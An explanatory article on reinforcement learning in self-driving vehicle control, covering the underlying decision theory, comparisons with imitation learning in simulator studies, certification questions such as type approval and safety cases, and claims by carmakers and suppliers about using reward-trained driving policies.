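# Reinforcement learning in self-driving control: its limited industrial use and the evidence certification would require

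## What does it mean for a self-driving system to learn from reward?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the outcome (the reward), and adjusts its settings to increase its total reward over time. In a self-driving vehicle, the part that learns is called the policy. It is a function, now nearly always a neural network, that maps what the vehicle perceives to an action or a planned path. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, link the growing interest in RL for driving to RL's victories over human champions at Go and drone racing. Carmakers and their suppliers adopted RL later than researchers did, mostly as one stage of training that ends before a car goes on sale. A car that kept learning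 from reward after it was sold would be much harder to approve.

### Where a learned policy sits in the car

Engineers usually describe a driving system as four jobs in sequence. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a picture of the surroundings, including the lane, the lorry ahead and the cyclist beside it. Prediction estimates where those road users will be in a few seconds. Planning picks a manoeuvre and a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake. Regulators divide the task similarly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a rule on driver assistance from the UN commission that hosts international vehicle rule-making, separates "tactical" functions (deciding on manoeuvres in real time) from "operational" ones (the basic control of the vehicle's motion).

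Most driving research with RL aims at planning, but the policies differ in how much of the driving they control. Li and colleagues describe policies that only choose a behaviour, such as changing lane or yielding, and leave a conventional controller to carry it out. Other policies output a trajectory, or set the steering angle and acceleration directly. Some designs use two policies, one to choose the manoeuvre and one to steer through it. A developer can also combine these steps in a single network that takes in camera images and outputs the whole path, which leaves engineers with fewer intermediate results to inspect when something goes wrong.

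### The decision problem

Papers on RL usually begin by writing the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five ingredients:

- A set of states $S$. For driving, *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists position, velocity and heading as the usual contents of a vehicle's state.
- A set of actions $A$, often acceleration and steering angle.
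- A transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action.
- A reward function $R$, which attaches a number to what just happened.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that arrive later.

"Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next. A still photograph of the road falls short because it does not show whether a lorry is braking. Adding speeds helps, but a car's sensors still cannot capture everything relevant, since a parked van may hide a child and no sensor reads another driver's intentions. The partially observable MDP extends the model to such cases, with the policy receiving observations that give only partial information about the true state.

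The return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on, and the goal of training is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over everything chance might do. In the notation of *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025), with $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, training maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

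The discount factor $\gamma$ effectively sets how far into the future rewards influence the policy, roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For a policy that acts ten times a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 100 steps, or ten seconds of driving.

### A car behind a lorry

For example, a car might be behind a slow lorry on a two-lane road, with a policy that picks one of two actions every ten seconds. If it picks *follow*, the car loses time, the reward is −1, and the car is still behind the lorry ten seconds later. If it picks *overtake*, the car gets past with probability 0.999, for a reward of 0, or collides with probability 0.001, for a reward of −5,000. The episode ends after either outcome of overtaking. The discount factor is 0.9. These numbers are chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

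Following forever gives a total reward of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − … = −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Overtaking immediately gives an expected reward of 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (−5,000) = −5. Waiting one turn and then overtaking gives −1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −5.5. The best policy is therefore to overtake immediately.

That answer is sensitive to how the problem is set up. If the collision is scored at −20,000, overtaking has a value of −20, so the best policy is to stay behind the lorry indefinitely. If the discount factor is instead cut to 0.5, following forever has a value of −2, and following is again best because later delays hardly count. If the state includes the lorry's indicator, and a flashing indicator means that the lorry will turn off after three more steps, following an indicating lorry has a value of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The best policy is then to overtake most lorries but wait behind one that is indicating.

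So far this is arithmetic rather than learning, since anyone who knows the probabilities can work out the answer. RL is for cases where nobody has them. Q-learning, one of the older methods, keeps an estimate $Q$ of the return from each action in each state and nudges it after every try:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that came next, and $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far each update moves the estimate. If both estimates start at 0 and $\alpha = 0.1$, one try at following moves its estimate to −0.1. The estimate for overtaking stays at 0 until the first collision, so overtaking looks better. A learner that overtakes 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of never colliding. A collision drops the estimate to −500, a hundred times too low, and it takes some 44 clean overtakes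 to bring it back to around −5. Those overtakes only happen if the learner sometimes picks the action with the worse estimate. This is called exploration, and it is undesirable on a public road.

Current driving research mostly uses newer methods. Li and colleagues name two as dominant, Proximal Policy Optimization and Soft Actor-Critic. Both train one network to pick actions and another to estimate the return, and both still need a great many trials. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) write that developers of physical systems typically train in a simulator because learning requires so much experience. The risk of real-world trial and error is another reason.

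Imitation learning instead uses recordings of human driving to train the policy to do what the human did in the same situation. Training involves no reward and no collisions. Behind the lorry, such a policy overtakes about as often as the recorded drivers did, whether or not they judged it well. RL can in principle find something better than the drivers' habits, but somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a collision, and the example shows how much the result depends on that number. With imitation, small errors can compound as the car drifts away from situations in the recordings.

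### Who supervises and who approves

A policy's mistakes matter more when no person is there to catch them. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns the level to the feature in use rather than to the car, so one car can offer features at several levels.

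Two of the levels matter most for RL. At Level 2, a form of driver assistance, the system steers and controls speed, but the human must supervise constantly and steer, brake or accelerate as needed, according to a summary chart from SAE (2021). At Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the system drives by itself and never requires anyone to take over, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. An error rate that is tolerable at Level 2 may be unacceptable at Level 4, because at Level 2 the driver's attention helps keep the car safe. However, according to UNECE's regulation, drivers are likely to watch a system less closely as it gets better.

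Countries also differ over who must vouch for a vehicle before it reaches buyers. Under type approval, as defined in the UN's revised 1958 Agreement on vehicle rules (United Nations, 2016), a public authority checks a type of vehicle or part against a regulation and declares that it conforms. The manufacturer then certifies that each one it puts on the market is "identical with the approved product". Under self-certification, the manufacturer vouches for its own vehicles with no official check beforehand. The United States uses self-certification, and its federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issues no type approvals (NHTSA, 2016), although it has run a compliance testing programme since 1968.

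A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the drafters of new UN rules on automated driving preferred this approach to a single pass mark. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026.

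A safety integrity level (SIL) is a target for how rarely a safety function may fail dangerously, graded from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. The car industry has its own version, ASIL A to D. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) puts SIL 4 at around one dangerous failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. An accuracy of 99%, which is considered excellent in ordinary machine learning, is worse by many orders of magnitude.

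### Before release, frozen, or still learning

"This car uses reinforcement learning" can mean different things. Most often it means that the developer used reinforcement learning (RL) in training before release. The policy learned by trying different actions, usually in simulation, where it could collide thousands of times without harming anyone. The result is a reward-trained policy, meaning one shaped wholly or partly by RL.

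The developer then fixes the network's parameters and installs it in cars. The network is now a frozen policy, which no longer explores or learns from reward and keeps the same parameters until the next software release. With in-service learning, by contrast, the policy continues to change after approval in response to rewards from real journeys.

The word "online" has two meanings here. Li and colleagues use it for RL in which the learner gathers its own experience instead of learning from a fixed set of recordings, and all of that gathering can take place in a simulator before release. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues use it for learning in the field. A company that collects data from customers' cars, retrains the system at its own data centre and ships an update has returned to training. The system is not learning in the field, because each version shipped is frozen.

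Training results do not establish how a frozen policy will behave on the road. A high return measures performance in the simulator under the chosen reward, and it carries over only as far as the simulator resembles real traffic. Checking the policy's outputs one at a time is also not enough. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that a policy affects the situations it later meets, so a series of decisions that each look sound can still end in a collision. The trial and error that leads some people to call RL reckless takes place during training. A frozen policy no longer explores, and its developer can test it at length before anyone rides in the car.

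Test drives, simulations and mathematical proofs all apply to one particular set of parameters. If a car keeps learning in service, those parameters change and the evidence no longer describes the policy driving it. Ten thousand cars that each learned from their own journeys would soon have ten thousand different policies, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that every vehicle be identical to the approved one. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues call the result a "one of a kind" system, and in 2023 they judged that unconstrained learning of this sort fell outside both existing and emerging safety standards. They consider a constrained version feasible, in which the developer accounts for every variant the learning could produce before the system goes to an assessor.

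## What can learning from reward do that copying human drivers cannot?

A policy trained by imitation learns from the situations that human drivers got into. In RL, the policy's own actions determine which situations it encounters, and it is scored on what happens next. Supporters of RL expect this to help most in situations that are rarely recorded, such as just after a small mistake or in the second before a collision. The experiments largely support this expectation, although nearly all were run in simulation.

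### How small errors grow

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example to copy, but on the road each action changes what the car perceives next. If a cloned policy steers slightly too far left, the car perceives the lane from an angle that the recordings rarely contain. The policy's next action is then more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further.

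Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Take a drive of $T$ steps in which each step costs at most 1. Suppose that the policy disagrees with a human expert with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations that the expert meets. If $J$ is the expected total cost (so lower is better), $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert, then

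$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square appears because the policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. A better bound holds if mistakes are recoverable and the error rate stays at $\varepsilon$ in the situations that the policy itself gets into:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

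A policy that acts ten times a second takes $T = 600$ steps in a one-minute drive. If it errs once in 10,000 steps, the first bound allows 600² × 0.0001 = 36 bad steps. If each mistake causes at most 20 bad steps, or two seconds of bad driving, the second bound allows 20 × 600 × 0.0001 = 1.2. Over ten minutes, the bounds are 3,600 and 12 bad steps. Beyond 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes, the first bound exceeds the number of steps in the drive, so it no longer limits how many can be bad.

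These are worst-case bounds. In some problems the total error does grow with the square of $T$, but a car on a wide, empty road may wander a little without harm. The proofs also do not involve RL. The smaller bound depends on training in situations that the learner reaches by itself, which Ross and colleagues achieved with an imitation method called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The learner drives, an expert labels each situation with the right action, and the developer adds the labeled situations to the training data and retrains the learner. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros.

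RL also trains on situations the learner reaches. It needs only a reward, not expert labels, but a reward carries less information than a correct answer.

### Copying the wrong cue

Cloning learns which actions go with which observations, whether or not one causes the other. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a car whose brake indicator is visible to the policy. The indicator is lit in the recordings whenever the driver brakes, so a network can predict braking very well from it. When that policy drives, it may fail to brake for a pedestrian, because the indicator lights up only after somebody has braked.

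de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed the problem in standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. They found that giving a cloned policy more information can make it drive worse. In the brake example, hiding the indicator would force the network to look at the road.

RL can break a false link of this kind by letting the policy act on it. In a simulator, a policy that waits for the indicator before braking hits the pedestrian and receives a poor reward. Again, RL is not the only remedy. De Haan and colleagues proposed either letting the policy act in its environment or asking an expert about selected cases.

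Recordings of good driving also contain few dangerous situations. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that human drivers in the United States cover about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. At an average of 40 km/h, that is more than 20,000 hours of driving. Even a recorded crash would be of little use to a cloned policy, which would learn to copy the driver who crashed. It needs examples of drivers recovering from dangerous situations, which good drivers seldom get into. An RL policy crashes in simulation, and each crash makes the actions that led to it less likely.

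### The first experiments

In the earliest of these results, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), a randomly initialised network learned to follow a lane using images from a single camera. The reward was the distance the car travelled before the safety driver took control. All the trial and error took place on a real car, and the network learned the task in a handful of training episodes.

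Wayve, the British company behind the experiment, ran it on quiet country roads, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). A year later Wayve used imitation for complex city driving. A safety driver can take over when a learning car drifts across an empty lane, but the same trial and error in a city would put other people at risk. The experiment showed that RL could work on a real car, but not whether it would do better than imitation or work in traffic.

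*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), from the robotaxi company Waymo, compared imitation alone with a combination of imitation and RL on simple rewards. The researchers trained the combined policy on more than 100,000 miles of city driving and grouped simulated test scenarios by how likely a collision was. In easy scenarios, which the recordings covered well, imitation performed well by itself. In the hardest scenarios, the combination had over 38% fewer failures than imitation alone, though about six in ten of those failures remained. This pattern fits the theory, since recorded examples of the hardest scenarios are scarce.

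### Adding reward to an imitation-trained policy

Waymo's researchers gave the policy a reward as well as examples to copy, and later teams have done the same with policies that work from camera images. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with 2,000 hours of expert driving. They picked out 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic and used 3D Gaussian splatting to rebuild each as a three-dimensional scene. The policy could leave the human driver's path and still receive realistic images from its new position. The team used 3,968 scenes for training and kept 337 for testing.

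Every version of the policy learned by imitation first, and the team then varied the mix of RL and imitation in the last stage of training. With imitation alone in that stage, the policy's collision ratio was 0.229, or about 77 of the 337 test scenes. With RL alone it was 0.143 (about 48 scenes), and with four RL steps for every imitation step it was 0.089 (about 30). The best of three other imitation-trained systems scored 0.270. With RL alone, the policy also strayed about 45% further from the human driver's path than with imitation alone, which is one reason to keep some imitation.

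The reward alone was not enough to produce this gain. Gao and colleagues also added training terms that pushed the policy directly towards the right response, such as braking when a collision lay ahead. Without those terms, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than with imitation alone.

The other vehicles in *RAD* only replay their recorded movements, so a driver who would have braked for the policy's car drives into it instead, and the policy cannot learn how people respond to its actions. The team also chose the scenes for their danger, so 30 collisions in 337 scenes is a poor guide to the collision rate in ordinary driving. *RAD* reports both the comparison of mixes and the final result on the same 337 scenes, which may overstate how well the winning mix performs.

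Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a smaller gain in *MindDrive*. Their policy, developed with the carmaker Xiaomi, is a vision-language-action model, a language model that takes in camera images and produces driving actions. It picks from seven speed commands and six path commands, such as "slow down" or "change lane left", and a second set of parameters turns the choice into a path. After imitation training, the policy practised in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where it earned +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision, running a red light or another serious error. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers on RL in CARLA alone and lists the move from simulation to real roads among the field's persistent problems.

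RL raised the policy's success rate on a 220-route test from 49.3% to 55.1%. However, the test appears to include the 44 routes that the policy practised on. Success on those routes rose from 29.6% to 38.6%, or from 13 routes to 17. Success on the other routes, which is the fairer measure, rose by 4.7 points, from 54.7% to 59.4%.

The gain was also fragile. Fu and colleagues got their best result from two rounds of practice per route. With further rounds, success fell to 45.1%, below its starting level, which they attribute to the policy forgetting what it had learned earlier. Ordinary RL, without a term that held the policy close to its imitation-trained starting point, reached only 46.7%.

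The chipmaker NVIDIA uses a similar training method on a much larger model. Its 2026 announcement, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, describes Alpamayo 2 Super, a 32-billion-parameter driving model, as "RL post-trained", meaning that RL followed the main training. It also introduces AlpaGym, a tool that lets other developers run RL in closed-loop simulation, where the policy's actions change what happens next. The announcement is evidence that a major supplier thinks RL is worth using, but it gives no before-and-after figures for the RL stage, so readers cannot use it to measure the benefit.

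### Learning without human examples

Some policies are trained without imitation. In *V-Max*, Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025) trained one at the car-parts supplier Valeo, using short traffic scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The simulator gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles and road edges, so it did not have to interpret images. Training took 36 hours on a single graphics processor. The team compared the policy with a cloned policy and a rule-based planner.

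| Policy | Scenarios completed | Counting only at-fault collisions | Normal start, 294 scenarios | Disturbed start, 294 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 97.4% | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.5% |
| Cloning | 79.4% | about 88% | 84.6% | 35.2% |
| Rule-based planner | 92.8% | 97.7% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Recorded human driver | 98.1% | 98.1% | – | – |

A scenario counts as completed if the car avoids collisions, stays on the road and does not run a red light. RL's 18-point lead over cloning is partly due to the test. As in *RAD*, the other vehicles replay recorded movements, so a car that drives more slowly than the original human gets hit from behind. The cloned policy covered only 87% of the distance the human did.

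If only at-fault collisions count, RL's lead over cloning shrinks to about ten points. The published results give 93.0% for cloning and 88.1% for another RL method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), but these two figures seem to be swapped. Otherwise, PPO would score worse when some of its failures are excluded than when all of them count, and cloning's separate failure rates imply a score of about 88%. The rule-based planner comes within 0.3 points of RL on this count. Charraut and colleagues say that they put most of their tuning effort into the RL policy and that this probably held cloning back.

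Of the tests in these studies, the disturbed starts come closest to measuring compounding error directly. The team added random shifts to the first second of the car's path, then let the policy drive. RL lost three points and cloning lost almost fifty. Even an under-tuned clone should not lose that much unless it has trouble recovering, so this result is better evidence for RL than the main score.

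RL did worse than cloning on comfort, however, meeting the standard in 53% of scenarios against 93% for cloning. Its performance also depended on which dataset it was trained on. The version trained on Waymo's recordings completed 87.7% of scenarios from another dataset, nuPlan, while a version trained on nuPlan completed 95.3%.

In *V-Max*, the other traffic came from recordings of people. Self-play doesn't need even those recordings, because the policy learns in traffic made up of copies of itself. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy this way for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, which took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. A single network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, with up to 150 of them in each simulated world.

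The team gave each copy its own random reward weights so that they would not all drive alike. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the traffic. Each copy knew its own weights but not those of the others, so it had to cope with drivers it could not predict. Some skills took a long time to learn. In one test, a crash blocked all but one lane of a highway, and the policy did not merge reliably until it had driven about 90 million km.

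The team then tested the policy in three outside simulators without further training, and it beat the best specialist system in each. The policy had 187 collisions in one of these simulators, which was built on 44,097 of Waymo's recorded scenarios. The team reviewed the collisions itself and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the rest involved simulated drivers who swerved into the car, or scenarios that began with two road users already overlapping.

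In a long-running simulation, the policy averaged over three million kilometres between incidents, more than three times the human average of 829,000 km between police-reported crashes. The two numbers are hard to compare because every other road user in the simulation was the same policy, set to put safety first, and the simulator supplied the positions that a real car would have to work out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that nobody can make claims about the physical world until such a policy has moved out of simulation.

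There is also a theoretical reason for caution about self-play. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's famous successes were in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A Go program that can beat every copy of itself is hard for anyone to beat. But driving is partly cooperative, and copies of a driving program can learn to cooperate through conventions that no human shares.

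This seems to have happened when Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen tried to build a system like Apple's for the streets of Tartu, Estonia (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026). They set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between two cars with the same policy, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, where a human driver would expect to go first. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The training had included no reward for giving way at stop lines, and the cars had found their own way of sharing the road.

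The Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on a CARLA test where Apple's scored 93. The gap may be largely due to scale, since the Tartu policies were a tenth of the size and had trained on between 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Apple's. One of the two Tartu policies collided with vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Apple's did, and lost most of its points by breaking traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues still consider the Tartu policies' collision and off-road rates too high for real streets.

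Other work suggests that scale will not solve every problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for 100 billion steps and tested them both among copies of themselves and among simulated drivers of another standard type. More training did not close the gap in collision rates between the two tests. The paper describes Apple's random reward weights as a highly effective answer to this problem. The newest systems add other kinds of variety. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Apple's reliance on synthetic maps, and *SHRED* (October 2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own ways of moving and their own rewards.

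### The case for better imitation

Most of these experiments compare RL with the weakest form of imitation, which learns from a fixed set of recordings. A developer can add recovery examples, either with DAgger or by shifting a recorded car out of its lane and supplying a path back. These examples should help with the disturbed starts that made the cloned policy fail in *V-Max*.

Larger models also help. Fu and colleagues report that ORION, a system trained by imitation, completed 54.6% of the test routes, almost the same as *MindDrive* after RL. ORION's language model is about fourteen times larger than *MindDrive*'s, so it would need more computing power in the car. More recordings of the same ordinary driving help less, since they contain few near-collisions and may leave a misleading cue in place.

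A third option is to plan while driving. The car generates several possible paths, predicts what other road users will do and rejects any path that leads to a collision. The planner in *V-Max* works roughly this way, using hand-written rules, and it nearly matched RL when only at-fault collisions were counted. In 2023 it won the closed-loop part of a public contest, the nuPlan challenge, against learned planners that all used some form of imitation. The contest was not a fair test of RL because, according to Charraut and colleagues, it provided no environment for training it.

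Imitation also teaches behaviour that is hard to learn through RL. Recordings contain many conventions, such as who goes first at a junction, and Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to score whether a car gave way properly. They suggest adding human data for such behaviour. *SPACeR* (2025) does something similar by rewarding self-play policies for behaving like a model of human driving.

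The Valeo and Apple policies show that RL can learn to drive without human examples when a simulator supplies the positions of everything nearby. In *V-Max*, adding imitation to RL lowered the completion rate from 97.4% to 96.6%. But Charraut and colleagues write that RL alone still fails at driving from camera images, mainly because its training signal is too weak for the large networks that perception requires.

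In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), self-play RL directly from images also needed too much computation, so the researchers trained their camera-based policy with a version of DAgger inside a self-play simulation. They then adapted it to real-world images and tested it on benchmarks. For a car that drives from its own cameras, developers usually have to decide in practice how much RL to add after imitation.

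## How far is reinforcement learning used in cars on the road today?

For years, RL for driving was mostly a research subject. In their 2020 survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Kiran, Sobh and colleagues included an introduction to RL for the car industry, where they said it was "not well known". Several of them worked in that industry, at the parts supplier Valeo and the French company Navya. The survey called RL for driving an emergent field and listed real-world deployment among its open problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following* (2024), a paper on a driverless racing car, summarizes the survey as finding that most of the methods had been shown to work only in simulation.

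That is good evidence about published research, but weaker evidence about products. Kiran and colleagues noted that no academic work had yet reviewed real-world deployments of RL in driving. Later surveys have a similar gap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered work up to June 2026 and still found RL less dominant than imitation in end-to-end driving, where developers train every step from sensor input to planned path together, for a single goal. But it excluded proprietary systems with too little technical detail to compare, which probably rules out much of what is on sale. Evidence about what carmakers do therefore comes largely from their own announcements.

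### Why carmakers started with other methods

Carmakers already had planners and controllers that worked and that engineers could inspect. One classical method that Kiran and colleagues describe is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which can hold a car at a target speed. If $e(t)$ is the gap between the target speed and the actual speed, the command to the throttle is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

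The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error built up so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. If the car keeps overshooting its target speed, an engineer can adjust three numbers, one for each term.

Model predictive control (MPC) is more elaborate. Many times a second, the controller uses equations for the car's motion to predict where different sequences of steering and braking commands would lead. It picks the sequence with the lowest penalty, carries out the first command and starts again. The penalty might combine distance from the lane centre with harsh braking, and the engineer can rule out some outcomes, such as leaving the road.

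MPC is closely related to RL. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, and Kiran and colleagues point out that optimal control can be treated as a kind of RL in which known equations describe how the car moves. In practice, MPC optimises while the car is driving, using a cost and a motion model that engineers can read, whereas RL optimises during training and produces a network with a great many parameters, which is then installed in the car. When an MPC controller brakes for no obvious reason, an engineer can look up the cost of each option it rejected, but a network that outputs a path directly leaves no such record.

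Hand-built systems have weaknesses too. Guan and colleagues note that a perception module tuned to detect objects well may still leave out information the planner needs. Vijay Badrinarayanan, vice president of AI at Wayve, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). Wayve has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells the alternative, but rules for unusual events are hard to write.

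Claims Journal reports that only a few researchers were pursuing end-to-end driving a decade ago, that many developers now use it at least in part, and that Tesla switched to it a few years ago. This shift to learned planners made RL much easier to adopt, because RL adjusts a policy's parameters and a hand-written planner has few to adjust. A company that already has a network trained by imitation can add an RL stage without redesigning the car.

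### Cars that people can buy

In August 2025 the Chinese driving-software supplier Momenta (2025) announced that its R6 model would go into the Buick Electra L7, a saloon from General Motors' joint venture with SAIC. Momenta called R6 China's first truly mass-produced end-to-end system based on RL. The car offers driver assistance, including help with city driving and parking. Momenta said R6 drew on 70 million clips and more than 3 billion kilometres of real driving, and on simulations of hard cases such as pedestrians stepping out from between vehicles. Elsewhere in the announcement, it referred to learning from "tens of millions of kilometers", roughly a hundred times less. The smaller number may be the portion selected for training, but Momenta did not explain it.

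Momenta gave more detail about its next model, R7, in April 2026. R7 is built around a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. According to Momenta (2026), training has three stages:

1. The world model learns from a large body of real-world data how traffic and objects behave.
2. Momenta uses it as a closed-loop simulator.
3. The driving policy practises in that simulator through RL, over tens of millions of simulated runs.

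A simulated driver in a world model can brake when the policy's car pulls out, unlike the replayed traffic in *RAD*. But the policy also learns from the world model's mistakes, so if simulated drivers always braked, it would learn to pull out too often.

Momenta said that R7 had entered mass production, but did not name any car that uses it. It supported its claims about R7's skill with demonstrations, such as the car anticipating a falling apple, and gave no collision figures. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Auto China 2026* (2026) based its report of the launch on statements by Momenta's chief executive. More than 800,000 cars had some Momenta system by then, up from nearly 300,000 a year earlier. Momenta did not break that total down by model, so the total does not show how many cars have reward-trained policies.

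Tesla's statements are shorter but more specific. Its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, comes with release notes for owners, which Tessie, a company that makes software for Tesla owners, republishes. The notes for version 14.3.4, in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), mention RL three times:

- Tesla "upgraded" the RL stage of training, which implies that the stage already existed.
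- For small animals, Tesla concentrated RL training on harder examples and added rewards for "better proactive safety".
- For traffic lights at complicated junctions, Tesla trained on hard examples from customers' cars.

These notes are good evidence that Tesla uses RL but poor evidence of what RL achieves, because the same release brought a new vision encoder, the part of the network that interprets camera images, and rewritten software that Tesla credits with a 20% faster reaction time. An owner who notices better driving cannot tell which change caused it. Tessie's *2026.27.11 release notes & statistics* includes the notes for version 14.3.10, which came out 100 days later. Those notes repeat the FSD list word for word, so readers cannot tell from them what changed in between.

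Tesla also says that FSD and its Robotaxi service now use a unified model. If so, Tesla also uses RL in training the policy that drives its taxis.

### Driverless taxis

Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, makes the most direct claim about driverless cars. It describes PonyWorld, in development since 2020, as a "full reinforcement learning training system" that runs from cloud training to deployment in vehicles, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Launches PonyWorld 2.0, a Self-Improving Physical AI Engine for Autonomous Driving*. The trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Pony.ai already applies the second version across its Level 4 driverless fleet. In *Pony.ai at WAIC 2026* (2026), the company describes a virtual environment for training the policy in complex interactions with other road users.

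Pony.ai had around 1,160 robotaxis at the start of 2026 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of the year, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*. The company holds a permit for fully driverless commercial service across Shenzhen. If its account of its training is accurate, paying passengers are already riding in driverless cars whose driving policies were trained partly with reinforcement learning.

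Pony.ai argues in *The Evolution of Pony.ai's World Model* that more recordings of human driving looked increasingly unlikely to turn driver assistance into Level 4. The experiments on recovery and rare events give this some support. Pony.ai also says that moving to RL and world models had become the consensus in the United States and China by 2026. That claim is harder to accept from a company with a product to promote, especially since Guan and colleagues still find imitation dominant in published work.

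Waymo, which has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, is more guarded about its use of RL. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls closed-loop simulation essential for making use of RL. It also describes an onboard layer that checks each path the driving system proposes and that itself incorporates techniques like RL. Neither remark establishes that RL trained the policy that proposes the paths. Waymo's researchers showed in 2022 that adding RL to imitation learning helped in hard scenarios, so the company has probably not dropped the idea, but this is an inference.

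Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance technology, uses self-play, much as Apple's researchers did. Its system, Artificial Community Intelligence (ACI), puts simulated cars, buses and pedestrians on maps of real roads and trains the driving policy among them, according to Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026). The simulator runs fast because it gives the policy the positions of road users instead of realistic images. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that ACI is based on multi-agent RL, in which many learners share one environment. Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, said that the company can reach a billion hours of training overnight. That would be about twelve times the training of Apple's policy, which was equivalent to 9,500 years, or about 83 million hours.

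It is less clear which cars have benefited. Shashua told investors in January 2026 that the idea had been "fully productized", but Schwiger's report of the same call describes a layer that Mobileye is still developing. Mobileye's technology is in more than 230 million vehicles, but that figure covers all its products. Its robotaxi project with Volkswagen was due to begin its first US deployments later in 2026.

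### Suppliers whose customers decide

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, the driving model it post-trained with RL, is now available for commercial use. Earlier Alpamayo models were released for research and development, but NVIDIA has put the whole family under a licence that lets carmakers adapt the models and sell the results. NVIDIA intends Alpamayo 2 Super to run in data centres, where carmakers can use its outputs to train smaller models that fit in a car, a process called distillation.

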